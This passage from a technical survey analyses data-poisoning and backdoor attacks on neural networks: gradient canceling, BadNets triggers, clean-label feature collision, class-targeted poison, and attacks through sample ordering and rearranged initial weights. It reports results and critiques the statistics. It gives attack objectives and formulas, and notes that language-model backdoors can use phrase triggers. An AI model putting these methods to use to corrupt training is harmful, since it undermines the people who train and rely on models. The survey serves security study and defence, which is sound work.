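In the one-parameter example, suppose the attacker wants $\theta=0.5$. The nine clean samples contribute a slope of $9(0.5-1)=-4.5$. A poisoned sample contributes $x(0.5x+1)$, which cancels this at $x\approx2.16$, so one sample is enough. If $x$ can't exceed 1, each poisoned sample contributes at most 1.5 and the attacker needs three.

In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) developed this idea into an attack called Gradient Canceling. They got the bad weights by directly altering a trained network's weights, within a limit on the size of the change. The next table shows the accuracy drops for the same kind of convolutional network on MNIST. The poison fraction is the amount of poison divided by the size of the clean training set.

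| Poison added | TGDA | Gradient Canceling, any pixel values | Gradient Canceling, valid pixel values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.11 | 9.55 | 5.87 |
| 10% | 1.31 | 20.10 | 12.50 |
| 100% | 4.76 | 23.80 | 13.32 |

The last column matters more to an attacker who has to submit actual pictures, because an image file can't store a pixel darker than black or brighter than white. Even with this limit, the drop at 3% is five times TGDA's. The gap suggests that the 2022 results were due as much to a weak attack as to a robust network. On CIFAR-10, 3% poison from Gradient Canceling lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 13.73 points, compared with 5.54 for TGDA.

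The paper slightly understates the accuracy drop caused by the bad weights themselves. The altered convolutional network scored 73.24%, which is 25.89 points below the clean 99.13%, but the paper gives the drop as 24.78 points, which is the difference from 98.02%, the accuracy after TGDA. If the drops in the table contain the same error, the true drops for Gradient Canceling are about a point larger.

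### How much poison an attacker needs

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), Kearns and Li gave a limit that holds for every learning method. Suppose two possible rules agree on all inputs except one kind, which makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the real data. Each training sample is malicious with probability $\beta$, and the attacker always supplies the disputed input with the wrong label. In the training data, that input has its correct label with frequency $(1-\beta)\varepsilon$ and the false label with frequency $\beta$. The two are equal when

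$$\beta=\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

At this point the training data look the same whichever rule is true. A learning method can only guess, however much data it has, and a wrong guess gives an error of $\varepsilon$. No method can therefore guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ if the malicious share is $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ or more.

Here $\beta$ is the poisoned share of the enlarged training set, $k/(N+k)$. If the poison is measured as a share of the original set, $\varepsilon=k/N$, the limit is $\varepsilon$, so with 3% added poison, no method can guarantee an error below 3%.

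On MNIST, this worst case would require a group of digits, 3% of the total, that the network could learn to classify only from examples in that group. Real digits share strokes and shapes, so clean digits outside the group also help the network classify those in it. The bound is also not a maximum, since Gradient Canceling caused a drop larger than the poison fraction. Muñoz-González and colleagues consider this line of theory too pessimistic about practical learning.

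Lu and colleagues asked a narrower question in 2023: how much poison does it take to make training end at one particular set of weights? Their answer is easiest to follow for logistic regression with two classes. Imagine scaling up all the weights slightly. If the weights misclassify many clean samples, this raises the clean loss, at some rate $r$. Training can end at these weights only if the poison cancels that rise. But scaling up the weights can lower the loss on a poisoned sample at a rate of at most 0.28, however extreme the sample, because a sample that the model already fits confidently has almost no loss left to reduce. The attacker therefore needs

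$$\frac{k}{N}\ge\frac{r}{0.28}.$$

If $r=0.05$, for example, any poison that produces those weights must be at least 18% as large as the clean training set.

For neural networks, a similar argument about the last layer gives an amount of poison that is necessary but may not be sufficient. The two-class formula gives 98% for the convolutional network's bad weights, almost one poisoned digit for every clean one. Lu and colleagues found that this formula predicted success better than the ten-class formula, but only the ten-class formula, which gives about a quarter as much, is a proven limit here. Both amounts are above 3%, so 3% poison could not have produced the chosen weights, although it still lowered accuracy by 9.55 points. The threshold is specific to those weights, and others that misclassify just as many digits may need less poison.

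The damage poison can do also depends on the data. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran four leading attacks on linear classifiers with 3% poison. The error rose by less than 4 percentage points on telling 1s from 7s or 6s from 9s in MNIST, by about 9 on photographs of dogs and fish, and by more than 30 on Enron, a spam dataset. The attacks performed similarly on most datasets, so the differences came mainly from the data.

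Suya and colleagues proved for a simplified model that a linear classifier resists poisoning when the classes are far apart, each class varies little, and the attacker can only choose samples from a narrow range. The MNIST pairs largely fit this description. The analysis covers only linear classifiers, but it suggests that a small accuracy drop on MNIST may not mean a small drop on other data.

### Poison recomputed during training

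In all the attacks so far, the attacker fixes the poison before training starts. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) assumes a much stronger attacker, who sees the current weights before every update and adds newly designed images to each batch. The attacker first calculates a gradient that would damage the network, then searches for images and labels that produce a similar gradient.

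The experiments used a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. In the strongest attack, poison with valid pixel values made up 1% of each batch, and training diverged in three of four runs. But training did not collapse when the victim used Adam, a common update rule that rescales each step. With 10% poison, the best validation accuracy under Adam fell from 67.1% to between 63.6% and 65.7%, depending on the attack, and the network took 10 to 19 passes through the training data to reach it instead of 4.

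The 1% isn't comparable with the 3% in the earlier experiments. Over fifty passes, an attacker who supplies 1% of every batch can send about half as many different images as the clean training set contains. The attacker also needs continuous access to the victim's weights, which someone who posts pictures on the web wouldn't have. A 2026 attack that left a fully connected network with 86–88% accuracy also interferes with the training procedure, so it isn't comparable with a fixed set of poisoned digits either.

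Recent MNIST studies don't necessarily use stronger poison. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tests label flips and backdoors on logistic regression, linear support vector machines and random forests, so its label-flip results can't show how much accuracy a convolutional network would lose to poison designed by nested optimisation.

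## Poison designed to leave accuracy high

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) poisoned the training of MNIST networks to add a backdoor that made them misread digits with a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner. The attack failed on at most 0.09% of those digits. On ordinary digits, the poisoned networks' error was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than a clean network's, so a customer who tested only on ordinary digits would have accepted the networks.

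### Why overall accuracy can hide an attack

Accuracy is an average over the test set, so an attack on a small group of images barely changes it. Suppose the group makes up a share $s$ of the test set. If accuracy falls by $a$ points on the group and by $b$ points on all other images, the overall drop is

$$sa+(1-s)b.$$

The table gives the drop on MNIST's 10,000 test digits when the attack has no side effects, so that $b=0$.

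| Effect of the attack | Extra errors on the test set | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|
| Misreads one chosen digit | 1 | 0.01 points |
| Misreads a tenth of the 980 test 0s | 98 | 0.98 points |
| Misreads every test 0 | 980 | 9.80 points |
| Misreads every digit with a trigger that no test image carries | 0 | 0 points |

A 0.98-point drop in accuracy would double LeNet-5's error from 0.95% to 1.93%, well outside the usual range for a clean LeNet. Adding 35 errors on 0s would raise the total error to 1.30%, which is still within that range. But the error on 0s alone would rise by 3.6 points, which a tester who checks each digit separately would notice.

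An attack can also lower accuracy through $b$, if the poison worsens the network's predictions on images that the attacker doesn't care about. Khalid and colleagues proposed adding noisy images instead of replacing clean ones, a modest attempt to keep such losses small.

### Room for both tasks

The attacker wants weights that give a low loss on ordinary images and also a low loss on the attacker's own inputs, paired with the attacker's answers:

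$$\min_\theta\;L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+\lambda L_{\text{attack}}(\theta).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight on the second task. If the attacker adds $k$ poisoned images to $N$ clean ones, ordinary training minimises this sum with $\lambda=k/N$, apart from a constant factor, so the victim's own training optimises the attacker's objective. Poison meant to lower clean accuracy needs nested optimisation because it has to counteract training, which reduces the loss on clean images.

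The two losses conflict only where the network can't distinguish the attacker's inputs from ordinary ones. Gu and colleagues checked that the corner they used for the trigger is dark in every clean image. A linear classifier, for example, computes a score for each digit as a weighted sum of the pixels. In a clean image the corner pixel is zero, so its weight has no effect on the answer. If an image of a 7 scores 12 points higher for "7" than for "0", setting the corner pixel's weight for "0" to 13 makes the classifier answer "0" when that pixel is fully bright.

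A convolutional network can learn a first-layer filter that responds to an isolated bright dot. The filter uses the same weights at every position in the image, so it can't respond to the corner alone, but later layers can use the dot's position. In LeNet-5, such a filter has 25 weights and one bias, out of 60,000 trainable parameters in the network.

Some backdoors are too complicated for a linear classifier. Suppose the trigger, a bright pixel, should turn every digit into the next one, with 9 becoming 0. In a linear classifier, the pixel adds a fixed amount $c_k$ to the score for each digit $k$, whatever the rest of the image shows. Turning 0s into 1s requires $c_1$ to be larger than $c_0$, turning 1s into 2s requires $c_2$ to be larger than $c_1$, and so on, until turning 9s into 0s requires $c_0$ to be larger than $c_9$. These conditions can't all hold. The model has to combine the trigger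 with the shape of the digit, which a network with hidden layers can do.

### BadNets on MNIST

Gu and colleagues used a network like LeNet but larger. It had two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 feature maps, each followed by average pooling, then a fully connected layer of 512 units and ten outputs. It had about 281,000 weights, nearly five times as many as LeNet-5. Its error was 0.50% when trained on clean data.

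To poison the training set, they picked images at random, added a triggered copy of each with a false label and kept the originals. The network thus saw the same digit twice with different labels, and only the trigger distinguished the two versions. One trigger was the single bright pixel, and another was a small pattern of bright pixels in the same corner. (In a language model, the trigger can be a phrase.)

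BadNets tested the single-pixel trigger on all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The 0.09% failure rate came from turning 1s into 5s. MNIST's test set has 1,135 images of 1s, so 0.09% is one image.

Clean error ranged from 0.05 points below that of the clean network to 0.17 above. By Jordan's formula, two clean networks with 0.5% error can differ by about 0.10 points by chance, and the largest of 90 differences would normally be bigger than that. The range isn't centred on zero, so the backdoor may have raised clean error by a few hundredths of a point on average. The error of the clean network used for comparison may also have been slightly low by chance.

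They also trained a network to label every triggered digit as the next one. Its clean error was 0.48%, and it failed to give the attacker's answer on 0.56% of triggered digits. For each digit, the number of clean test images misclassified changed by no more than about two, so testing each digit separately wouldn't have revealed the attack either.

Gu and colleagues don't state the poison fraction for these results. In a separate test, the attack still worked when poison made up 10% of the training set. Larger amounts made the trigger more reliable but raised the error on clean images. In some cases they had to change the learning rate or the batch size before training would converge. The results therefore apply most directly to a dishonest firm that controls the training. An attacker who can only contribute images might do less well.

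Average accuracy can hide damage to one class, as the traffic-sign experiments in BadNets show. BadNets trained a detector to mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign had a small sticker on it. When the sticker was a picture of a bomb, the detector classified 94.2% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on ordinary signs fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. When the sticker was a yellow square, the average fell by only 0.7 points and the attack worked on 90.3% of stickered stop signs. It also worked on a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it.

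Further training on clean data weakened this kind of backdoor but didn't remove it. Gu and colleagues took a network trained on US traffic signs, with a backdoor that made it assign random wrong classes to signs carrying the trigger. They retrained its fully connected layers on clean Swedish signs. It then classified 74.9% of ordinary signs and 61.6% of triggered ones correctly, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network with no backdoor.

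### Label flips and backdoors on the same data

Khan and Abusaqer compared the two attacks in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*. They used 8,000 training and 2,000 test images from MNIST, and the same numbers from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. They tested logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (SVM) and a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees.

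Label flipping gave randomly chosen images a random wrong label. The backdoor attack put a 3 by 3 white square in the bottom right corner of images from classes other than 0 and changed their labels to 0. Both attacks overwrite existing samples, so 5% poison means 400 of the 8,000 training images. Each cell with three values gives the results for 5%, 10% and 20% poison, and drops are in percentage points.

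| Data and model | Clean accuracy | Drop from label flips | Drop from backdoor | Backdoor success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 2.40 / 4.15 / 7.05 | −0.05 / 0.25 / 0.25 | 98.56% / 98.89% / 98.84% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00% | 2.75 / 3.55 / 4.95 | 0.70 / −0.15 / 1.15 | 99.61% / 99.56% / 99.56% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 0.55 / 0.35 / 0.75 | −0.05 / 0.30 / 0.50 | 100% / 100% / 100% |
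| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | 1.90 / 3.20 / 5.00 | 0.65 / 0.45 / 0.95 | 96.67% / 98.83% / 98.67% |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65% | 5.15 / 6.60 / 6.00 | 0.50 / 0.25 / 3.30 | 99.28% / 99.50% / 99.39% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | 0.70 / 0.60 / 0.20 | 0.00 / 0.70 / 0.10 | 99.22% / 100% / 100% |

With 20% of the training data poisoned, label flips caused logistic regression to misclassify 141 more MNIST test digits. The backdoor added five errors and succeeded on 98.84% of digits containing the trigger. Across nine MNIST cases, the backdoor changed accuracy on clean digits by at most 1.15 percentage points, and in three of them accuracy rose slightly.

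Khan and Abusaqer used one random seed throughout. The SVM's accuracy on MNIST dropped by 1.15 points, but with 2,000 test images, the standard error of the difference between two independent results is about 1.2 points, so chance could account for the drop. The SVM's 3.30-point drop on Fashion-MNIST is more likely to be real.

The backdoor worked almost as well with 5% poison as with 20%. For the two linear models, one reason may be that Khan and Abusaqer subtracted each pixel's training-set mean and divided by its standard deviation. If a pixel is white in the share $p$ of training images that carry the trigger and black in the rest, its rescaled value in a triggered image is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. That is 4.4 with 5% poison and 2.0 with 20%, so a rarer trigger gives a stronger signal.

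The random forest was the most accurate model and the least affected by label flips, but the backdoor still worked on every triggered MNIST digit, so resistance to one kind of poison is not evidence of resistance to another. None of the three models in the table is a neural network, but both linear models learned the backdoor, which supports the argument that a backdoor needs little capacity.

### Attacks on one class

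An attack that makes a network misclassify half of all 9s lowers its accuracy on MNIST by about 5 points. The same error rate on one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories would lower accuracy by 0.05 points. An attack on a whole class is therefore harder to detect from overall accuracy when there are more classes.

Zhao and Lao (2020), in *Class-Oriented Poisoning Attack*, designed one attack that makes a network assign nearly all inputs to one class and another that ruins accuracy on one class while preserving it on the others. They tested only the first, which isn't designed to be stealthy, on LeNet-5 with MNIST. They took a trained LeNet-5 with 99% accuracy and trained it further on only one poisoned image, a modified 6 labelled 4. Its test error rose to 85.50%.

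With an unmodified 6 and the same false label, the reported results are an error of 19.00% and a change to 4 for 32.85% of the other digits. Those changes alone would produce an error of about 30%, so at least one of the two figures is wrong.

They tested the attack on a single class with photographs. On CIFAR-10, the class to ruin was "truck" and the false label was "airplane". Write $f_{\text{truck}}$ and $f_{\text{plane}}$ for the network's scores before it converts them into probabilities. In simplified form, each step changes a picture $x$ of a truck by

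$$x\leftarrow x+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x[f_{\text{truck}}(x)-\lambda f_{\text{plane}}(x)]\big),$$

so every pixel moves by a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that makes the picture more like a truck and less like an aeroplane to the network. The attacker then labels it "airplane". To fit that label, the network has to change its idea of an aeroplane much further than an ordinary truck picture would require. Zhao and Lao also strengthened the features of pictures from the other nine classes and left their labels correct, which helps keep accuracy on those classes.

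In one experiment, a network with 81.05% accuracy was trained for 20 more passes on 1,000 images, half of them poisoned. Accuracy on trucks fell by 51.14 points, and no other class lost more than 5.27 points. The average drop over ten equal classes was about 5.5 points, which an ordinary accuracy test would catch. When 10% of the images were poisoned, accuracy on trucks fell by only 7.89 points.

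The designed poison's advantage over simple label flips depended on the learning rate. In the main experiment, relabelling ordinary trucks as aeroplanes lowered accuracy on trucks by 8.01 points. At ten times the learning rate, relabelling lowered it by 41.30 points and the designed poison by 65.90, while accuracy on the other classes still held steady.

On ImageNet, Zhao and Lao added 100 poisoned images to 1,000 clean ones and lowered accuracy on the chosen category by 62 points. That drop alone would reduce overall accuracy by only 0.06 points, although they found it harder than on CIFAR-10 to preserve accuracy on the other categories.

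### Clean-label poison for a single image

Backdoors like those in BadNets need false labels, which a person checking the training set could spot. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes a method called feature collision that doesn't need false labels. Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify one particular 1 as a 7. The attacker takes an ordinary 7 and changes its pixels slightly until the network's last hidden layer (F6 in LeNet-5, which has 84 outputs) produces nearly the same numbers for it as for the 1.

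If $h(x)$ is that list of numbers, $t$ the target image and $b$ the ordinary image that the attacker starts from, the poisoned image minimises

$$\|h(x)-h(t)\|^2+\beta\|x-b\|^2.$$

The first term brings the values the network computes for the poison close to those it computes for the target. The second keeps the poison looking like the original picture, so a person will label it 7. When the victim trains the last layer, that layer has to learn to output 7 for the poison's values. The unaltered target produces almost the same values, so it is also classified as 7.

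Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a network already trained on ImageNet. They retrained only its last layer, to tell dogs from fish, on 1,800 clean photographs and one poisoned one. The attack succeeded for all 1,099 test images they targeted, one at a time. Clean accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 points, or about two test images, and by at most 0.4 points.

"Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks" attributes the perfect success rate to the size of the last layer, which had 2,048 weights for 1,801 training images and could fit all of them. The last layer of the teaching version of LeNet-5 has only 850 weights for 60,000 digits, so the network might misclassify a single poisoned digit and leave the target's classification unchanged.

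The attack was much weaker when the victim retrained every layer, because the earlier layers learned to separate the poison from the target. One poisoned image was no longer enough, so Shafahi and colleagues used 50 and blended a copy of the target into each at 30% opacity. On CIFAR-10, these images made up about 0.1% of the training set and made the network classify a bird as a dog in about 60% of attempts.

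They also attacked the 50 correctly classified aeroplanes about which the network was least confident. They succeeded with 70% of these, compared with 53% of randomly chosen aeroplanes. If the 53% comes from 30 trials, like their other tests with random targets, the difference is only about 1.5 standard errors.

### Hard and easy targets

A much larger experiment confirms that the choice of target matters. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used gradient matching, a way of designing poison so that training on it changes the weights in much the same way as training on the mislabelled target would. The poisoned images had correct labels and made up 1% of CIFAR-10's training set.

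They tried to make networks classify 100 test pictures of aeroplanes as each of the nine other classes, and repeated each attack on eight networks. The average success rate was 78.94%. Of the attacks, 58.67% succeeded on all eight networks, while 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

To predict which targets are hard to attack, Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean networks and counted how often the networks classified each test image correctly throughout training. Attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 aeroplanes with the highest counts and 93.83% of the time on the 50 with the lowest. The poison may not account for all of the second figure, because clean networks already misclassify many of those images. Xu and colleagues mention removing cases in which a clean network already gave the attacker's answer, but only for a later analysis.

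The attack also succeeded more often with more poison. For pictures of dogs, 1% poison succeeded with 96.3% of hard targets and 98.8% of easy ones, while 0.1% succeeded with 26.3% and 66.2%. Success also depended on which wrong class the attacker chose. For ships, the average success rate was 67% for the most difficult wrong class and 93% for the easiest.

On a different network, VGG-13, gradient matching succeeded on only 9.4% or 21.9% of the hardest targets, depending on which wrong class the attack aimed for. A second attack, bullseye polytope, succeeded on none of them. A success rate published for one network and one attack therefore does not reliably predict the rate for another.

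The method for predicting hard targets has little predictive power for a typical picture. For 200 randomly chosen aeroplanes, the correlation between the count and the success of gradient matching was only −0.144. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, attacks often succeeded more with the targets that the method predicted would be hard. Xu and colleagues attribute this to noisy training, with only 500 images per class.

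The experiments did not include MNIST. Networks learn to classify most MNIST digits correctly within a few passes through the training data. If images learned early are harder targets for clean-label poison, as on CIFAR-10, most of these digits would be hard targets. An attacker who needs one particular cheque misread would then have much less chance of success than one who can choose among many cheques.

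### Three meanings of stealth

"Stealthy" can mean that clean accuracy doesn't change, that the poisoned images look normal to a person, or that they pass automated checks. An attack can be stealthy in one of these ways and obvious in another. The MNIST backdoors in BadNets left clean accuracy almost unchanged, but anyone who looked at the poisoned samples would have seen digits with the wrong labels.

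In *Are You Tampering With My Data?*, Alberti, Pondenkandath and colleagues (2018) changed one pixel in every training picture of one CIFAR-10 class and left all labels correct. The change is hard to see even for someone who knows where to look. Networks learned to recognise the class by that pixel. When the researchers changed the same pixel in test pictures of another class, four of the networks misclassified between 74.1% and 98.9% of them.

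Accuracy looked normal during training because the validation images had the altered pixel too. But the attack was designed to make networks misclassify unaltered images of the first class. If they misclassified all of these, accuracy on a clean CIFAR-10 test set would drop by about 10 points. A tester would miss the attack only if the test images came from the same altered source as the training images.

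Shafahi and colleagues' poison comes closest to being stealthy in both respects. Their own impression is that a copy of some targets is hard to notice when blended in at 30% opacity. Such a copy would probably be easier to see on MNIST, where a faint second digit would show up against the black background.

Automated checks can find poison that has no visible effect on accuracy. In Khan and Abusaqer's MNIST experiment, 20% backdoor poison raised the share of training images labelled 0 from about 10% to about 30%, so counting the labels would have exposed it. Clean-label poison does not change those counts, and Shafahi and colleagues say it also evades checks for training samples that lower accuracy.

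Zhao and Lao suggest that their poison could get past defenses that filter out unusual samples, but they base this on earlier work with other attacks and don't report a test. Defenders can also examine the trained network instead of the data. Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters in their MNIST networks that responded specifically to the trigger, and three groups of neurons in their traffic-sign network that were active only when the trigger was present.

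## Corrupting the training procedure instead of the data

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, cut a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs from 90.51% to between 26% and 31% by changing only the order in which it received the training images. They left every image and label unchanged, so inspecting the dataset by eye, counting its labels or searching it for unusual samples would have revealed nothing wrong.

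Sample order is one of five parts of the training procedure that an attacker can corrupt while every training sample stays genuine.

| Point of attack | Access the attacker needs | Why a check of the dataset finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Sample order | The software or disk that supplies samples during training | Every image and label is genuine |
| Starting weights | The library code that sets them | The attack comes before the network sees any data |
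| Loss code | One function in the training program | The poisoned images exist only in memory, during training |
| Updates in shared training | One or more of the participants | The server never receives the participants' data |
| Hardware | The processor, physically or through a remote fault | The images are intact, and only the calculations go wrong |

A customer who outsources training also can't be sure that the firm used the dataset it received. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks the training procedure rather than the data, by repeating parts of the training on servers from several providers and comparing the resulting weights. When half the providers were planting backdoors, this identified 99.6% of the malicious ones. The method assumes that some providers are honest and that the dishonest ones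 don't cooperate with each other.

### Why the order of samples matters

Each update starts from the weights that the previous one left. Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$, and half its training samples have the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ and the other half $\tfrac12(\theta+1)^2$. The average loss is lowest at $\theta=0$. With a learning rate of 0.1, each sample of the first kind moves the weight a tenth of the way towards 1, and each sample of the second kind moves it a tenth of the way towards −1. If the two kinds alternate, the weight settles within about 0.05 of zero. If 100 samples of the first kind come first and 100 of the second kind follow, the weight ends almost exactly at −1, where the loss on each sample of the first kind is about 2, compared with 0.5 at $\theta=0$.

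For two samples with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ and Hessians $H_1$ and $H_2$ at the starting weights, training on the first and then the second gives approximately

$$\theta-\eta(g_1+g_2)+\eta^2H_2\,g_1.$$

Reversing the order changes only the last term, to $\eta^2H_1g_2$. The order of one pair of samples therefore has little effect when the learning rate $\eta$ is small, but a full pass contains many pairs.

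### Reordered batches and sorted images

In Shumailov and colleagues' attack, the attacker doesn't need to see the network. The attack code sits between the stored data and the training program, for example in the file system or in the software that draws random samples. During the first pass through the data, it copies the samples and trains a substitute network on them. It then ranks the samples by the substitute's loss and supplies them in an order based on that ranking, such as lowest loss first. The substitute can be much weaker than the target, as in the attack on ResNet-18, which used LeNet-5.

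The attacker can reorder whole batches or sort the images into new batches. Reordering leaves each batch a random mixture of images, so its gradient is still roughly right. Sorting produces batches of only easy or only hard images. The ranges in the table cover four orders.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | AG News, text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
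| Batches rearranged | 78.2–79.7% | 51.5–54.0% | 90.4–91.8% |
| Samples sorted | 26.1–31.0% | 18.0–31.4% | 56.5–89.2% |

These accuracies are the best reached during training. When the attacker sorted the photographs, the networks reached them in the first pass, while the attacker was still collecting data, and afterwards mostly did no better than guessing. When the attacker only rearranged batches, ResNet-18 reached over 99% accuracy on its training images, compared with 95.5% in normal training, so a victim who watched only training accuracy would have thought training was going well.

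Batch order probably explains little of the 11 to 12 point drop from rearranged batches. In those runs the attack reused the data from the first pass in later passes. When Shumailov and colleagues resampled the data in every pass, rearranging batches lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 1.64 points, while sorting images still reduced it to 35% in one such test. The CIFAR-10 runs also used the Adam update rule with a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times its default, and larger steps increase the effect of order.

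A short attack can have a lasting effect. When Shumailov and colleagues rearranged batches only in the tenth pass, ResNet-18 was still 3 points less accurate after a hundred passes.

They also planted backdoors using only genuine images. The attacker privately adds a trigger to some images, calculates the gradient they would produce with a false label, and searches the real training set for a batch with a similar gradient. On CIFAR-10, a VGG16 network gave the attacker's answer for 91% of images carrying a flag-like pattern across the whole picture when the attacker could see its weights. Its clean accuracy was 78.5% instead of 79.6%. With nine white lines as the trigger, success fell to 34%, compared with 11% for a clean network. This attack repeats some images, so a record of the samples used in training could expose it, whereas a rearranged pass still uses every image exactly once.

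### Rearranged starting weights

Most current networks apply a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit) to each weighted sum. For a unit with weights $w$, bias $b$ and input $x$, the sum is $z=w\cdot x+b$ and the output is $h=\max(0,z)$. The gradient for the weights is

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial w}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\partial\ell}{\partial h}\,x & \text{if } z>0,\\[4pt] 0 & \text{if } z<0.\end{cases}$$

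A unit learns nothing from an image for which $z$ is negative. If $z$ is negative for every training image, all its gradients are zero and its weights stop changing, a failure called dying ReLU. In the first layer this is permanent under the plain update rule, because the unit's inputs are the fixed training images. A unit in a later layer can recover if earlier layers change what they send it. (The 1998 LeNet-5 used a smooth S-shaped function instead, so attacks on ReLU apply only to later versions.)

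In *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019) cause this failure by rearranging the random initial weights. Suppose a layer has two inputs, both equal to 1, and two units that share the weights −2, −1, 1 and 2. Each unit outputs zero if its weighted sum is negative. The attacker gives both negative weights to the first unit and both positive weights to the second, so their outputs are 0 and 3. The next layer has the same four weights. The attacker puts the positive weights on the connections from the first unit and the negative weights on the connections from the second. The sums in the next layer are then −3 and −6, so both outputs are zero and no signal gets through. Rearranging the weights doesn't change their mean or spread in either layer, so these statistics look normal.

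Blocking a network completely would be obvious, so Grosse and colleagues also tested an attack that leaves a chosen number of units active. The attack limited a fully connected network to at most 50% accuracy on MNIST, compared with over 98% normally, but ten active units were enough to restore normal accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy fell from over 90% to just over 50%. For a LeNet on CIFAR-10, it fell from 65% to about 50% or 43%, depending on how many filters they altered. They trained 50 networks per setting for 200 or 300 passes and used the best accuracy from each run, so neither an unlucky seed nor slow training explains these losses.

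A second version, soft knockout, changes how many of the small weights the attacker groups together. It gave the attacker much less control. Fully connected networks either failed to learn at all or reached normal accuracy after more passes than usual. Low accuracy early in training therefore doesn't mean that the damage will last.

The attacker needs to alter the library code that sets the weights. Grosse and colleagues looked at 115 questions about failing networks on programming forums and found only one answer that would have pointed towards such an attack. A victim who suspects the attack can easily fix it by drawing new weights with independent code. On MNIST, 50% accuracy would raise suspicion at once. The attack is more dangerous on a new task, where nobody knows what accuracy to expect.

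### Silencing units through the data

In *Let the Neurons Die* (September 2026), Li, Qiu and colleagues tried to silence ReLU units without changing the victim's starting weights. Their attacker knows the network, the loss and the training data. In the first attack, the attacker chooses which genuine MNIST images come first in training. In the second, the attacker adds synthetic images, and the victim shuffles the enlarged training set.

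The ordering attack builds its list one image at a time. It draws 5,000 candidates from the training set. For each unused candidate, it trains a copy of the network on the list so far plus that candidate, then records the sum of the weights in a chosen layer. It adds the candidate that gives the lowest sum to the list. When a layer's inputs are zero or positive, lower weights tend to push $z$ below zero. If the copy goes through the whole list each time, choosing 100 images takes about 25 million single-image updates, about twenty times as many as LeCun and colleagues used to train LeNet-5.

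The victim then trains on the chosen images followed by the rest of MNIST. The table gives clean accuracy for each number of chosen images.

| Passes completed | Normal order | 20 first | 50 first | 75 first | 100 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.96% | 93.02% | 92.73% | 91.95% | 92.06% |
| 2 | 95.45% | 94.77% | 94.20% | 93.77% | 93.82% |
| 3 | 95.35% | 95.31% | 94.85% | 94.59% | 94.42% |
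| 4 | 95.62% | 95.42% | 95.15% | 95.23% | 94.85% |
| 5 | 95.93% | 95.39% | 95.67% | 95.27% | 95.04% |

The run with 100 chosen images first ended 0.89 points below the normal run. That is about three standard errors for a test set of 10,000, so the choice of test digits is unlikely to explain the drop. Variation between training runs is a more likely explanation, because each column comes from a single run. Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks had a standard deviation of 0.56 points between runs after four passes, and if that spread applied here, a gap of 0.89 points between two runs would be unremarkable. All four ordered runs ended below the normal one, but they are all compared with that same run, so if it was lucky, all four would look worse. The final drop also didn't grow steadily with the number of chosen images, since it was smaller with 50 than with 20.

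The batch size also matters, but Li and colleagues don't report it. If the victim averages over 64 images per update, the 100 chosen images affect only the first two updates, and their order within each batch has no effect.

### The synthetic images

The second attack uses gradient inversion, a technique that researchers developed to reconstruct private images from the gradients they produce. Li and colleagues first put their own copy of the network into a harmful state $\theta^*$. They reach it either by training on 75 ordered images or by soft knockout. For a digit $c$, they calculate the gradient $g_c$ that images of that digit produce in this state. They then adjust the pixels of a synthetic image $x$ to minimise

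$$1-\frac{\nabla_\theta\ell(x,c)\cdot g_c}{\|\nabla_\theta\ell(x,c)\|\,\|g_c\|}+\lambda R(x),$$

where the gradients are taken at $\theta^*$. The fraction is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction, and $R$ is a penalty for images that don't look natural. Each synthetic image gets the label $c$. Unlike a change of order, these images are part of the training set, so a check of the dataset could in principle find them.

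Li and colleagues added 200 images with one label to the 60,000 originals, a poison fraction of 0.33%. They tested each digit separately and also all ten sets together. With images made from the ordered state, nine of the ten single-digit runs ended at about 86–88% accuracy after five passes, versus about 96% for clean training. The run with images labelled 9 stayed close to normal throughout. With images made from soft knockout, eight runs ended at around 87%. The run for 9s recovered in the fourth pass, and the run for 6s jumped from 86–87% to 94–95% in the fifth.

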